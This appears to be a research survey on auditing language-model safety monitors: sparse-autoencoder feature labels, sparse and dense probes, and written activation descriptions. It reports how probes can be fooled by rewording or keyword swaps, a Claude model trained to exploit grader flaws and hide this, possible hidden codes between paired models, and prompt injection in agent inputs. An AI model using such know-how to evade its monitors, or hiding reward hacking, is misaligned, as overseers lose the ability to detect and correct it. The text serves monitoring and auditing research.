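Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a description as a hypothesis about the feature. If a monitor is to rely on it, a text should fit the label whenever the feature is active, and the feature should be active whenever a text fits the label. The most active texts can't confirm the second of these, and they confirm the first only for strong activations. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 texts are about making weapons, and a feature labeled "making weapons" behaves like this:

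| Activation | Texts | Texts about making weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 20 |
| Weak | 60 | 20 |
| None | 9,920 | 60 |

The labeling model receives the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly, and the label fits all of them. A monitor that raises an alarm only on strong activations will have no false alarms but will catch only 20 of the 100 texts about weapons. If it raises an alarm on any activation, it will catch 40 of them but also flag 40 texts that aren't about weapons.

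Scoring can miss the 60 texts about weapons on which the feature is inactive. A scorer typically compares active texts with a random sample of inactive ones, and fewer than 1% of the inactive texts here are about weapons. A sample of 20 inactive texts would include no weapons texts 89% of the time.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for these misses by having language models write new texts with the same meaning as a feature's activating examples, then checking whether the feature was active on them. Many features that seemed easy to interpret often failed this test, and human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven SAE designs they tried. One likely cause is feature absorption.

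Weak activations matter because a probe multiplies them by the same weight as strong ones. If a monitor averages a feature over 50 tokens, an activation of 0.2 on every token counts as much as an activation of 10 on a single token. The feature's label describes the single strong activation, but weak activation across many tokens may be more common.

Auditors can rarely check a feature's label against a known right answer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features for which they can, because each responds to one word and its variants. In GPT-2 Small, 64% of the labels for these features contained the word. Requiring the word itself is strict, since the label "days of the week" would fail for a feature that responds only to "Tuesday". But an auditor who read that label would wrongly expect the feature to respond to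 "Wednesday" too.

A label can also be true but too broad to distinguish one feature from another. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test that checks whether an explanation also fits unrelated features.

### A monitor for tool use at Barclays

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of the bank Barclays present a monitor whose main selling point is its readable labels. It is designed for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps and can call external tools, for example to look up a share price or send an email. An agent may skip a call it needs or make one that does damage. Before each step, a probe uses the model's activations to predict whether the step requires a tool. If the probe predicts that it does, a second probe rates the risk of the call as low, medium or high.

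The probes were trained on Nemotron, Nvidia's collection of recorded agent tasks. They cover two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The monitor averages the activations of the last 32 tokens, passes the average through sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at several layers, and applies logistic regression to selected features. The probe for tool need uses 200 features on GPT-OSS and 2,000 on Gemma, and both risk probes use 1,000.

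An appendix compares these probes with dense ones on the same kind of activations. The table's last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer, calculated from the published counts for the SAE tests.

| Task and model | SAE probe | Dense probe | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, GPT-OSS | 75.3% | 81.8% | 51.5% |
| Tool need, Gemma | 71.4% | 81.0% | 50.9% |
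| Risk, GPT-OSS | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Risk, Gemma | 88.5% | 96.3% | 86.7% |

The dense probe is better on all four tasks, by up to 9.6 points. The SAE risk probes look accurate mainly because most tool calls are low-risk, and they score less than 2 points above a rule that always predicts "low". They are still useful for finding the rare dangerous calls, since the GPT-OSS version identified 49 of 69 high-risk steps.

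Tatsat and Shater also tested the probes on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with a different format, without retraining them or adjusting their thresholds. For tool need, the SAE probe was correct more often than the dense probe on GPT-OSS (87.6% vs. 84.7%) but less often on Gemma (77.7% vs. 81.9%). For risk, the dense probe did better on both models, but no probe was correct much more than half the time.

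The rise from 75.3% on familiar data to 87.6% probably reflects how often this benchmark requires a tool. The error rates that Tatsat and Shater report for the agents imply that about 88% of the steps needed one. Always predicting a tool would therefore have matched the best probe, so these agreement figures can't show how well either kind of probe transfers.

Tatsat and Shater readily concede that the dense probe is more accurate. They keep the SAE version because an operator can trace a warning to named features, which they consider essential for audits and for finding the cause of a failure. Their case therefore rests largely on what the names reveal. These are the labels of the top five features for tool need:

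| GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| mathematical expressions, numbers | punctuation, numbers, list sequences |
| numbers and numerical data | numerical data: quantities, years |
| legal and formal language | high-frequency common words, punctuation |
| numerical values, sequences | professional training, evaluative terms |
| coordinates, measurements | nouns: projects, systems, structures |

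### A shortcut or a failed explanation?

None of these labels mentions tools, missing information or the need to look something up. One possible explanation is that the labels are accurate and the monitor relies on a shortcut. Many Nemotron tasks involve calculations or financial data, so numbers may be more common in steps that require a tool. A monitor that depended on numbers would miss a request to check whether a colleague is free for lunch, and an auditor could have discovered that from the labels alone.

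Alternatively, the features may track something relevant that the labels fail to describe. Tatsat and Shater's example gives some support for this. In a conversation about company finances, the probe's estimated chance that a tool was needed was 0.88 when the user asked for Tesla's income statement and 0.20 on the next step. The later context presumably contained at least as many numbers, so more numbers can't simply mean a higher score. The same probe gave only 0.02 to a request for another company's income and cash flow, which seems just as likely to need a tool, and its labels don't explain that score either.

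An auditor can't tell from the labels which of these readings is right, partly because Tatsat and Shater publish the labels without the features' weights. The auditor needs at least the sign of each weight, because a number feature with a positive weight might mean "this needs a calculation", while one with a negative weight might mean "the figures have already arrived".

The labels may also misdescribe what the monitor responds to. They are based on the individual tokens or short spans that activated each feature most, but the monitor encodes an average of 32 tokens, on which a feature can behave differently. Also, 13 of the top 20 features on GPT-OSS come from the last layer the monitor reads. Cho and colleagues found that deleting late-layer features changes a model's output directly, while deleting early ones mainly disrupts the layers that follow. For a late feature, a description of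 the words it makes more likely (which Lamsiyah and colleagues call output-oriented) may be more informative than a description of the words that activate it (input-oriented).

The labels are evidence that the monitor may use a shortcut, but as they stand they fail to explain what it responds to. They do give the auditor something specific to test, which the weights of a dense probe would not. The auditor can write pairs of requests that need the same tool, one with numbers and one without. If the score follows the numbers, the monitor has a shortcut, and otherwise the labels are misleading.

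The labels for the risk probes are more informative. On Gemma, all five top features concern passwords, logins or accounts. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels by keywords in tool names. Their high-risk group includes tools that change passwords and register users, as well as tools that send email and run commands on a computer. An auditor would reasonably suspect that the probe does worse on the email and command tools, and ask for its recall on each type of tool.

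Tatsat and Shater tested whether the top features mattered by setting them to zero on ten steps per model and rerunning the tool-need probe. On GPT-OSS, removing the top 10 features changed 4 of the 10 decisions and moved the predicted probability by 0.43 on average. On Gemma, removing the top 50 or 100 changed no decisions, and removing the top 200 changed only one. Removing random features had almost no effect.

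For GPT-OSS, a short list explains part of what the monitor does, but with only ten steps, the rate of changed decisions could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. For Gemma, even a list of 200 labels would leave most decisions unexplained, and it would be too long for anyone to read. The Gemma monitor is therefore hardly more readable than a dense probe, even though each of its inputs could have a label.

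The experiment also tests less than it seems to. Setting a group S of features to zero in a logistic regression changes the value inside the sigmoid by exactly

−Σ w_i z_i, summed over the features i in S

Anyone with the weights and activations could calculate this without an experiment. It shows which inputs the score depends on, but not whether their labels are right. Tatsat and Shater note that it does not change the language model, and they leave the question of what controls the model's tool calls to future work.

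### Ten features that detect names perfectly

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) intervened in the model, using a task simple enough to check every step. GPT-2 Small is given the start of a sentence, such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", and should continue with "Mary". Munigety trained a small SAE with 1,024 features on 2,000 such prompts, built from 16 names, and read its features at layer 9 on the last token. For every name, at least one feature was strongly active when that person was the recipient and almost inactive when they were the giver.

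As monitors, the ten most selective features each had an AUROC of 1.00. The test was easy, because the name did not appear in the negative examples, so a search for the word "Mary" would have done as well. But the features also distinguish recipients from givers, so they would probably have passed a harder test.

Munigety then removed features from GPT-2's activations. On average, removing one feature lowered the correct name's lead by about 0.7 logits on sentences where that feature's person was the recipient and had almost no effect on other sentences. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a drop of 0.7 roughly halves the odds in favor of the right name. Those odds started at about 40 to 1, so GPT-2 still answered correctly. Even with fifteen features removed at once, it was right 98% of the time.

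Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but the model has other ways to reach it. This is probably right, but removing fifteen features is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each of the ten most selective features belongs to a different name, so most sentences lost only one or two relevant features. A stronger test would have removed every feature related to Mary and then asked the model about Mary.

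The same fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full dictionary. A low figure is expected, because most name features are inactive in any given sentence and the activations also carry information about the place, the object and the sentence structure. But an auditor who reads only the name features learns nothing about most of what the model represents at that point.

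Rewording the sentences weakened the features' effect on the answer but not their ability to detect the recipient. In the new version, "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to", the features were almost as active as before and still had an AUROC of 1.00, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. The effect for the name Sid fell from 0.85 to 0.08, so that feature barely contributed to the answer even though a label such as "Sid is the recipient" was still accurate.

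When the sentences used new names, such as Anna and Peter, GPT-2 still chose the right recipient, but none of the ten features was the most active one for any of these names. Three other features were most active instead, including one for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The ten labels would have given an auditor an accurate description of the monitor on the original names, but no indication that it might miss new ones.

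Munigety also estimates that such a monitor could reduce the cost of misaddressed customer messages by 99.1%. The estimate uses assumed costs and the rate at which the features detect names, not the rate at which they detect the model's mistakes. GPT-2 made no mistakes on the original test sentences, so they could not be used to measure that second rate.

### When a label and a causal effect come apart

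Researchers often check a label by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations and watching how the output changes:

h_new = h + c d

Here, d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and c sets how far to push along it. If a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" controls disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings", then raising c should produce more of them and lowering it fewer.

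Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that trying one value of c is not enough. They steered a feature with roughly this label in Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, 97% of answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. At c = −200 the share fell to 61%, as expected from the label, but every answer also used a collective "we", up from 6% without steering. The new answers were as varied as normal text, so the model had not broken down. The label described when the feature was active, but an auditor could not have predicted the switch to "we" from it.

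In Qwen3 1.7B, disclaimers became rarer whichever direction the researchers steered the feature. At c = +500 the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore call the result clean on Gemma and only partly clean on Qwen. They screened 50 Qwen features without finding another convincing case, partly because strong steering made Qwen repeat itself, and they do not estimate how common such features are. They took the labels from their own experimental texts, and a broader collection might have produced better ones.

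Features can also have a joint role that their separate labels don't reveal. Three Qwen features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, none of which would lead an auditor to connect them with cooking. Suppressing one at moderate strength left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three at that strength sometimes produced a recipe with meaningless codes where the ingredients should be. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs across several prompts. The researchers found no such codes in 360 outputs when they suppressed five other sets of three features, although the text often deteriorated in other ways.

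Earlier work supports the same conclusion. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Huang and colleagues, who found little causal support for even high-confidence explanations of neurons, and Arad and colleagues, who found that features with a clear relation to the input seldom have an equally clear effect on the output.

A probe's weights can mislead in a similar way. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a dense probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the probe's top 100 features were not among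 the 100 to which the model's choice was most sensitive.

They then removed sets of 16 features from the model's activations and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by match with the probe and by activation | 17.6% |
| Near the top of both lists | 12.1% |
| Best match with the probe | 6.1% |
| Most sensitive for the model | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

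The features that best match the probe's direction may rarely be active, in which case removing them does little. Taking activation into account when choosing which features to remove nearly tripled the effect. This suggests that an explanation of a sparse monitor's alarm should list each feature's weight multiplied by its activation, not just the features with the largest weights.

The word "truth" could also mislead an auditor. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features from the top of both lists, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model toward answering "True", whether or not the statement is true. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, so the 12% overlap may not hold elsewhere.

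Even simple features differ in how much they affect the model's output. When Cho and colleagues deleted single-word features, the model's logit for the word fell significantly more than when they deleted comparable random features in 178 of the 208 layers tested. But the effect was often tiny. For features that respond to ordinary nouns, the average drop was 0.06 logits, and only 13% of them had an effect larger than 0.1.

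The effect of deleting a feature also depended on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues checked whether the word associated with a deleted feature kept roughly its old rank among the model's predictions at the same layer. In Gemma 3 1B, it did for 91% of features from one family of SAEs and 68% from another, so the activations at that layer made up for a lost feature more often with the first family than with the second. An auditor who switched dictionaries could therefore reach a different conclusion about a feature's importance even though the model was the same.

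### Detecting a problem and explaining the model

These results are a serious objection to some uses of named features but almost irrelevant to others. A monitor that flags questions about nerve agents only needs a feature that is active on such questions and inactive on others, whether or not the model uses that feature to write its answer. The relevant tests are recall, false alarms and performance on new inputs. A label is good enough if it lets the auditor predict which questions the monitor will flag.

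A feature's activation alone doesn't explain the model's behavior. Suppose a bank wants to know why its agent sent a payment to the wrong account, and the monitor shows a strong activation for "account numbers". That feature may have caused the error, or it may only have registered that the conversation was about accounts. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that different tests are needed to show that a feature predicts a text's sentiment, that it is useful for steering sentiment, and that it carries the model's own judgment of sentiment. To test the last claim, the auditor has to intervene in the model on the kind of input where the error occurred, because the effects on GPT-2 halved when the wording changed.

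Tatsat and Shater describe the Barclays monitor as estimating whether the model is preparing to call a tool, but they trained it on whether the reference solution used a tool, which is a fact about the task. GPT-OSS failed to make about a third of the calls it needed to make. The probe flagged 75.5% of the steps where it missed a call and 74% of all steps that needed a tool. The probe therefore appears to detect the need for a tool about equally well whether or not the model is about to call one. This makes it useful for catching omissions, but its flags are not evidence of what the model intended.

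### Scoring the sparse monitor

The five tests of auditability apply mainly to the monitor's own decisions, so a sparse monitor could pass most of them without explaining the model it monitors. How well it does on these tests depends on the number of features it uses.

| Test | Up to about 20 features | Hundreds or thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Trace an alarm to its causes | Yes for the arithmetic, but the labels need checking | No short list may account for the score |
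| Predict new alarms | Unproven | Unproven |
| Find a shortcut | Often gives a good lead | Gives leads only from the top features |
| Correct a fault by hand | Possible, with retesting | Difficult when the signal is spread out |
| Get the same account again | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Feature labels have worked best for finding shortcuts. Bricken and colleagues found the formatting feature in their biological weapons classifier by looking at its features, and the password labels at Barclays suggest a specific weakness to look for. Even an imprecise label can provide a valuable lead, because the auditor will test it on actual texts before drawing conclusions. But the people who found these leads had built the monitors themselves, and an outsider might find fewer.

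Correcting a fault by hand works best when a single feature causes it. Deleting a number feature from the Barclays monitor would leave several others with nearly the same label, and deleting all of them might remove something the monitor needs. The auditor would have to remeasure accuracy after each change, on inputs with and without the suspected cue.

The sparse monitor does worst on repeatability, since training a second dictionary on the same model can produce largely different features. Tatsat and Shater warn that the features they identified may change with the model version or how the SAE was trained. The signal's concentration in late layers may be more stable, but it is of little use to an auditor.

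None of these studies asked people to predict a monitor's alarms from its labels, although that would be the most direct test of how useful the names are. One group could receive the labels with their weights, and another only the monitor's purpose and some past alarms. Both groups would then predict the monitor's decisions on new texts. The second group is essential because anyone told that a monitor is meant to detect password theft can guess many of its alarms without seeing any features.

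## Can a dense probe be audited?

An auditor can't tell from a dense probe's weights why it gives a text a particular score, but can test the probe without feature labels by changing the text and seeing how the score changes. Researchers who have tried this found that some dense probes that performed nearly perfectly on familiar data were responding mostly to how a request was worded.

### Probes that respond to wording

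*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

Both of these test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a threshold that no longer fits the data could account for some of the misses. But the threshold alone can't explain why one probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts but about 10% of the ordinary requests in another new dataset. The probe's harmful training examples came from a set called ForbiddenQuestions, whereas HarmBench consists of instructions, so the probe may have learned to flag questions.

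Wang and colleagues then tested whether the probes relied on specific cues. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". On familiar data, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

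Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words. The evidence for instruction patterns is weaker than the evidence for trigger words. GPT-4o was told to use replacements that sound like the originals, which made some prompts odd. Rewording the prompts removed both the oddness and the sentence pattern, so either could have caused the alarms.

The training data also did little to make the probes learn anything better, because the harmless examples were ordinary requests that did not resemble the harmful ones. But when the researchers asked three of the models themselves whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time.

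*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a more extreme result. Removing the words that best predicted the label reduced the AUROC of linear probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models, which is much worse than guessing. At 0.10, a probe ranks the harmless prompt above the malicious one in 90% of pairs. The altered prompts still contained something that separated the two groups, but it shifted the scores in the wrong direction, so reversing the scores would produce a fairly good monitor.

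This could happen if a probe has learned cues that lower the score, which the strong words normally outweigh. Suppose a probe adds 4 points for alarming words and subtracts 1 for a polite opening, and that malicious prompts have both while harmless ones have neither. The malicious prompts score 3 and the harmless ones 0. Without the alarming words, the malicious prompts score −1 and rank below every harmless one. Alternatively, the deletions may have left the malicious prompts looking broken or unusually bland. The result is good evidence that the probes depended on the removed words, but it doesn't measure how they would score natural prompts that never contained those words. An auditor who repeats the test should also try deleting an equal number of unrelated words instead, to see how much of the change comes from damaging the text.

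*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a related fault in streaming probes, which score a text as it comes in. They often flag harmless professional questions that contain sensitive biological terms. The paper proposes training the probe to collect evidence from several parts of a text before it raises an alarm. It also reports that probes trained on ordinary models had AUROCs of up to 0.989 on models fine-tuned to use ciphers that replace individual characters, so these probes can't have relied on spelling. They could still be keyword detectors, because a model that understands a cipher may represent the dangerous word internally much as it would in plain text, and the probes may be detecting that representation.

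Probes meant to predict a model's behavior have a similar problem. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) found that such probes respond to the model's situation rather than to what it is about to do. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) reports that one probe separated a set of constructed examples perfectly but raised no alarm in any of 342 cases in which the model went on to act unsafely.

All of these results concern probes on raw activations. Wang and colleagues did not run a sparse probe on their altered prompts, and the other results don't show how one would have done on the same controls. We therefore can't say that sparse probes avoid these shortcuts.

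### Ways to check a dense probe

Matched pairs are the most direct check. The auditor writes two prompts that differ only in the property the monitor should detect, and two more that differ only in a suspected cue. This invented example gives a probe's scores before the sigmoid, with an alarm above 0:

| | Alarming words | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| Harmless request | 1.5 | −1.0 |

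A harmful request adds 0.6 to the score regardless of its wording, while alarming words add 2.5. This probe would flag the question about the Python process and miss a politely worded request for a weapon. It could still have an AUROC near 1.0 on familiar data if nearly all the harmful examples there contain alarming words and nearly all the harmless ones don't.

Pairs can also help repair the probe. *The Illusion of Intent* trains probes on pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and in a small pilot study this made them substantially better on such pairs. A builder can also correct the probe without retraining. Let s be the average difference in activations between prompts with the cue and matched prompts without it, scaled to length 1. The corrected weights are

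w' = w − (w · s) s

Since w' · s = 0, the score no longer changes when the cue moves the activations along s. This correction is the dense counterpart of deleting a named feature, and it has the same risk. If s overlaps with the direction for real harm, the correction also makes the probe less sensitive to harm.

Matched pairs only test cues the auditor has thought of. Without guessing a cue first, the auditor can remove words from a flagged text one at a time and see which deletions lower the score most. The auditor can also replace words rather than delete them, to keep the text natural. This will find a trigger word, but not a cue such as length or tone that belongs to the whole text.

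Another method that needs no guess is to run the probe on a large collection of ordinary text and read the passages that score highest. If a probe for harmful intent gives its highest scores to recipes and assembly manuals, it is probably detecting instructions. This method treats the probe's direction like a single SAE feature, so a language model could label it in the usual way, but the label would have the same defects as labels for SAE features.

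If an SAE exists for the model, the auditor can also express the probe's score in named features. The SAE splits the activation into h = b_dec + Σ z_i d_i + e, where d_i is the direction of feature i and e is the reconstruction error. Substituting this into the formula for a linear probe gives

w · h + b = (w · b_dec + b) + Σ z_i (w · d_i) + w · e

This decomposition is exact. Each term z_i (w · d_i) is feature i's contribution to the score, and w · e is the part of the score that the dictionary doesn't capture. The dense probe keeps its accuracy, and the auditor gets a list of contributions, as with a sparse probe, and a measure of how much the list leaves out. The list may be long, because a dense direction can overlap with thousands of features. The feature labels are also no more reliable here than elsewhere.

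None of these methods establishes that the model uses the probe's direction. An independent researcher's forum post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, proposes testing this by removing the direction from the model's activations and seeing whether the behavior becomes rarer. The post compares directions found by logistic regression with those found by taking the difference of class means. For refusals in a Gemma 2 model, removing the logistic regression's direction reduced the behavior, but removing the difference of means made refusals 3 percentage points more common. For sycophancy in a Llama 3 model, only removing the difference of means reduced the behavior. These results suggest that two probes for the same behavior can point in directions with quite different roles in the model. However, the post covers just two behaviors, and other parts of a model may restore what the researcher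 removes.

### How DeepMind found shortcuts in its data

DeepMind compared sparse and dense probes for harmful intent, and the dense probe was almost perfect even on new jailbreaks. An early version of the comparison used flawed data. Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE features that best separated the harmless Alpaca prompts from the harmful HarmBench ones, and one of the best appeared to be a feature for question marks. Some Alpaca prompts were questions, but the HarmBench prompts were all instructions. The team also found formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formats consistent before training the final probes.

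This may help explain why DeepMind's dense probe did so much better than those of Wang and colleagues, who also used Alpaca and HarmBench in some of their tests. DeepMind had removed the formatting cues and added harmless tasks containing harmful text, so its probe could not succeed by detecting instructions or alarming words. The studies also used different models and measures, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, it suggests better training data can remove much of a dense probe's dependence on wording.

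Smith and colleagues say that if they had used only dense probes, they might never have noticed the question marks except by reading the data by hand. They also acknowledge simpler ways to find such cues. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar shortcuts by running a dense probe on text used to train language models and reading the highest-scoring passages. Smith and colleagues expect that this would have worked on their data too, though they did not try it. Counting how often each word and punctuation mark occurs in each class would probably also have revealed the question marks, without using a model.

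The SAE's advantage was therefore mostly convenience, because it produced a short list of differences that nobody had to think of in advance. Since the shortcuts are in the data, the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model that the probe will monitor. Smith and colleagues suggest checking a dataset with the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 before training a monitor for a larger model. A company that prefers a dense probe could use named features to check its training data without putting an SAE into its product.

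### A dense probe that decides and an SAE that explains

Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, proposes using the two together. The preprint first introduces SAEGuardBench, a benchmark of eight ways to detect jailbreaks, on six datasets and four models. Probes on SAE features did worse than probes on raw activations in every model:

| Model | Dense AUROC | SAE AUROC | Difference |
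|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

Three of these gaps are far larger than the average loss of 0.015 that Kantamneni and colleagues found with 128 features. An AUROC of 0.477 is no better than chance, so the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B may have been unsuitable, or the probe may have learned something that did not carry over to the test data. Rahman reports that the gaps persist with other layers, wider dictionaries and nonlinear classifiers. He attributes them to the parts of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. A probe given both the features and the raw activations recovered between 88% and 106% of the dense probe's performance, so in at least one model adding the features made the dense probe worse.

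Rahman addresses this with a two-stage monitor called InterpGuard. A dense probe decides whether to flag a prompt, with an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out from training. An SAE processes the activations only if the probe flags the prompt, and InterpGuard then lists the most active features with their public labels. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the top ten features had a safety-related label. The design takes little compute, and it loses no accuracy because the SAE doesn't affect the decision.

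But the SAE isn't used to make the decision, so its list may not describe why the probe raised the alarm. InterpGuard ranks features by their activation, which doesn't depend on the probe's weights. If the builder replaced the probe with one that responds only to question marks, every prompt flagged by both probes would get the same explanation as before.

The 98% describes the content of harmful prompts and would be the same for any probe, so it doesn't address this problem. A more useful figure would be how often a safety-related feature appears in the top ten for harmless prompts that the probe flags by mistake. If that figure were also close to 98%, the explanations would make false alarms look justified.

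The formula for expressing a dense score in features offers a better second stage. Suppose a dense probe flags the harmless prompt "How do I kill a Python process that has stopped responding?" These numbers are invented:

| Part of the activation | Activation | w · d_i | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| programming and software | 4.0 | −0.1 | −0.40 |
| violent acts | 2.5 | 0.1 | +0.25 |
| requests that begin with "how" | 0.8 | 1.5 | +1.20 |
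| all other features | | | +0.10 |
| reconstruction error | | | +0.50 |
| constant terms | | | −0.60 |

The contributions add up to 1.05, for a score of 0.74. Removing the feature for "how" would lower the score to 0.46, below the threshold of 0.5, while removing the feature for violent acts would lower it only to 0.69. InterpGuard would list programming first and violent acts second, and a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the word "kill" caused the alarm. An auditor who ranks the features by contribution finds the real fault, and also sees that the reconstruction error, which has no label, contributes almost half as much as the feature for "how".

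An auditor could compare the two kinds of explanation by planting a shortcut in the probe's training data. InterpGuard's explanation could include the shortcut only if the shortcut's feature happened to be among the most active.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

A list of labels is a clumsy way to describe an activation, and some concepts have no feature of their own. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with written text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover h. Training them together minimizes

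L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, and first practice on summaries of ordinary text. The finished versions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could learn to pass information in a code that human readers would miss. Researchers at Anthropic checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes only slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

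The descriptions contain many false statements, and longer training did not make them rarer. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often right than names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens. They could check these patterns only for statements about the input text. Auditors most want statements about what the model intends or believes, and there is usually nothing to check those against.

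Even so, the descriptions have been useful as leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, even before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

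Anthropic also compared these descriptions with SAE features in an auditing exercise. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to find the root cause of the model's behavior. Agents with access to the descriptions could succeed without seeing any training data, while SAE features did not reliably help under any condition. The SAE had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for exploiting the grader, which was the idea that connected them.

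This result is important for auditing models with named features, but it has limits. The verbalizer started as a copy of the deceptive model, so it already contained knowledge of the flaws. The SAE had no comparable way to acquire that knowledge. When agents could search only the early training data that described the flaws, a plain search worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer did not mention the grading system.

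The exercise also concerned a model's hidden aim, not the reason for a monitor's alarm. A description of h has the same weakness as InterpGuard's list, because it would be the same whichever probe raised the alarm. However, an auditor could adapt a technique from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who edit a description, reconstruct activations from both versions, and use the difference, Δ, to steer the model. In one test, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description changed the model's rhyme about half the time. To test a suspected cause expressed in plain words, an auditor could instead calculate w · Δ, the change that the edit would make to a dense probe's score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not try this on a monitor, and it would depend heavily on how accurately the reconstructor handles the edited text.

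### A test on tool-using agents

Sinha tested dense probes and written descriptions on agents that read untrusted material, such as emails and calendar entries, where an attacker can hide instructions. Some agents obey these instructions, and others ignore them and carry on with the user's task. Sinha calls the presence of hidden instructions "exposure" and the agent's later unsafe action "commitment". A monitor that detects only exposure will flag every attack, including those the agent is about to ignore.

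The main test used 280 cases with Qwen2.5 7B. The agent obeyed the attacker in 141, ignored the attack in 99, and faced no attack in 40. Monitors are usually trained by contrasting the unsafe cases, here the 141, with all the rest. A dense probe trained this way flagged all 141 before the unsafe action, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent ignored the attack. Sinha then trained new probes only on cases with an attack, so that the presence of an attack could no longer predict the label. The table gives AUROCs for three models. Its last three columns show how well each classifier predicts, among attacked cases, whether the agent will obey.

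| Model | Usual training: detects an attack | Usual training: predicts obedience | Attacked cases only: probe | Attacked cases only: text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

The Mistral probe ranked safe cases with an attack below those without one. Sinha points out that 313 of the 353 safe cases in its training data contained an attack. But the proportion was almost the same for OLMo, whose probe ranked them in the correct order, so the mix of examples can't fully explain Mistral's result. A builder could not have predicted from the training data alone what any of these probes would learn, which is a good reason to test for both properties separately.

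Sinha argues that this way of training could have produced negative results like those of Fomin, David and LeVi, though he did not rerun their data. The training cases matter, but less than the table suggests, because the new probes also use logistic regression, while the original ones compare a case with the average of each class. When both sets of probes used the simpler comparison with class averages, the new training cases raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.672 to 0.763 and OLMo's only from 0.785 to 0.792.

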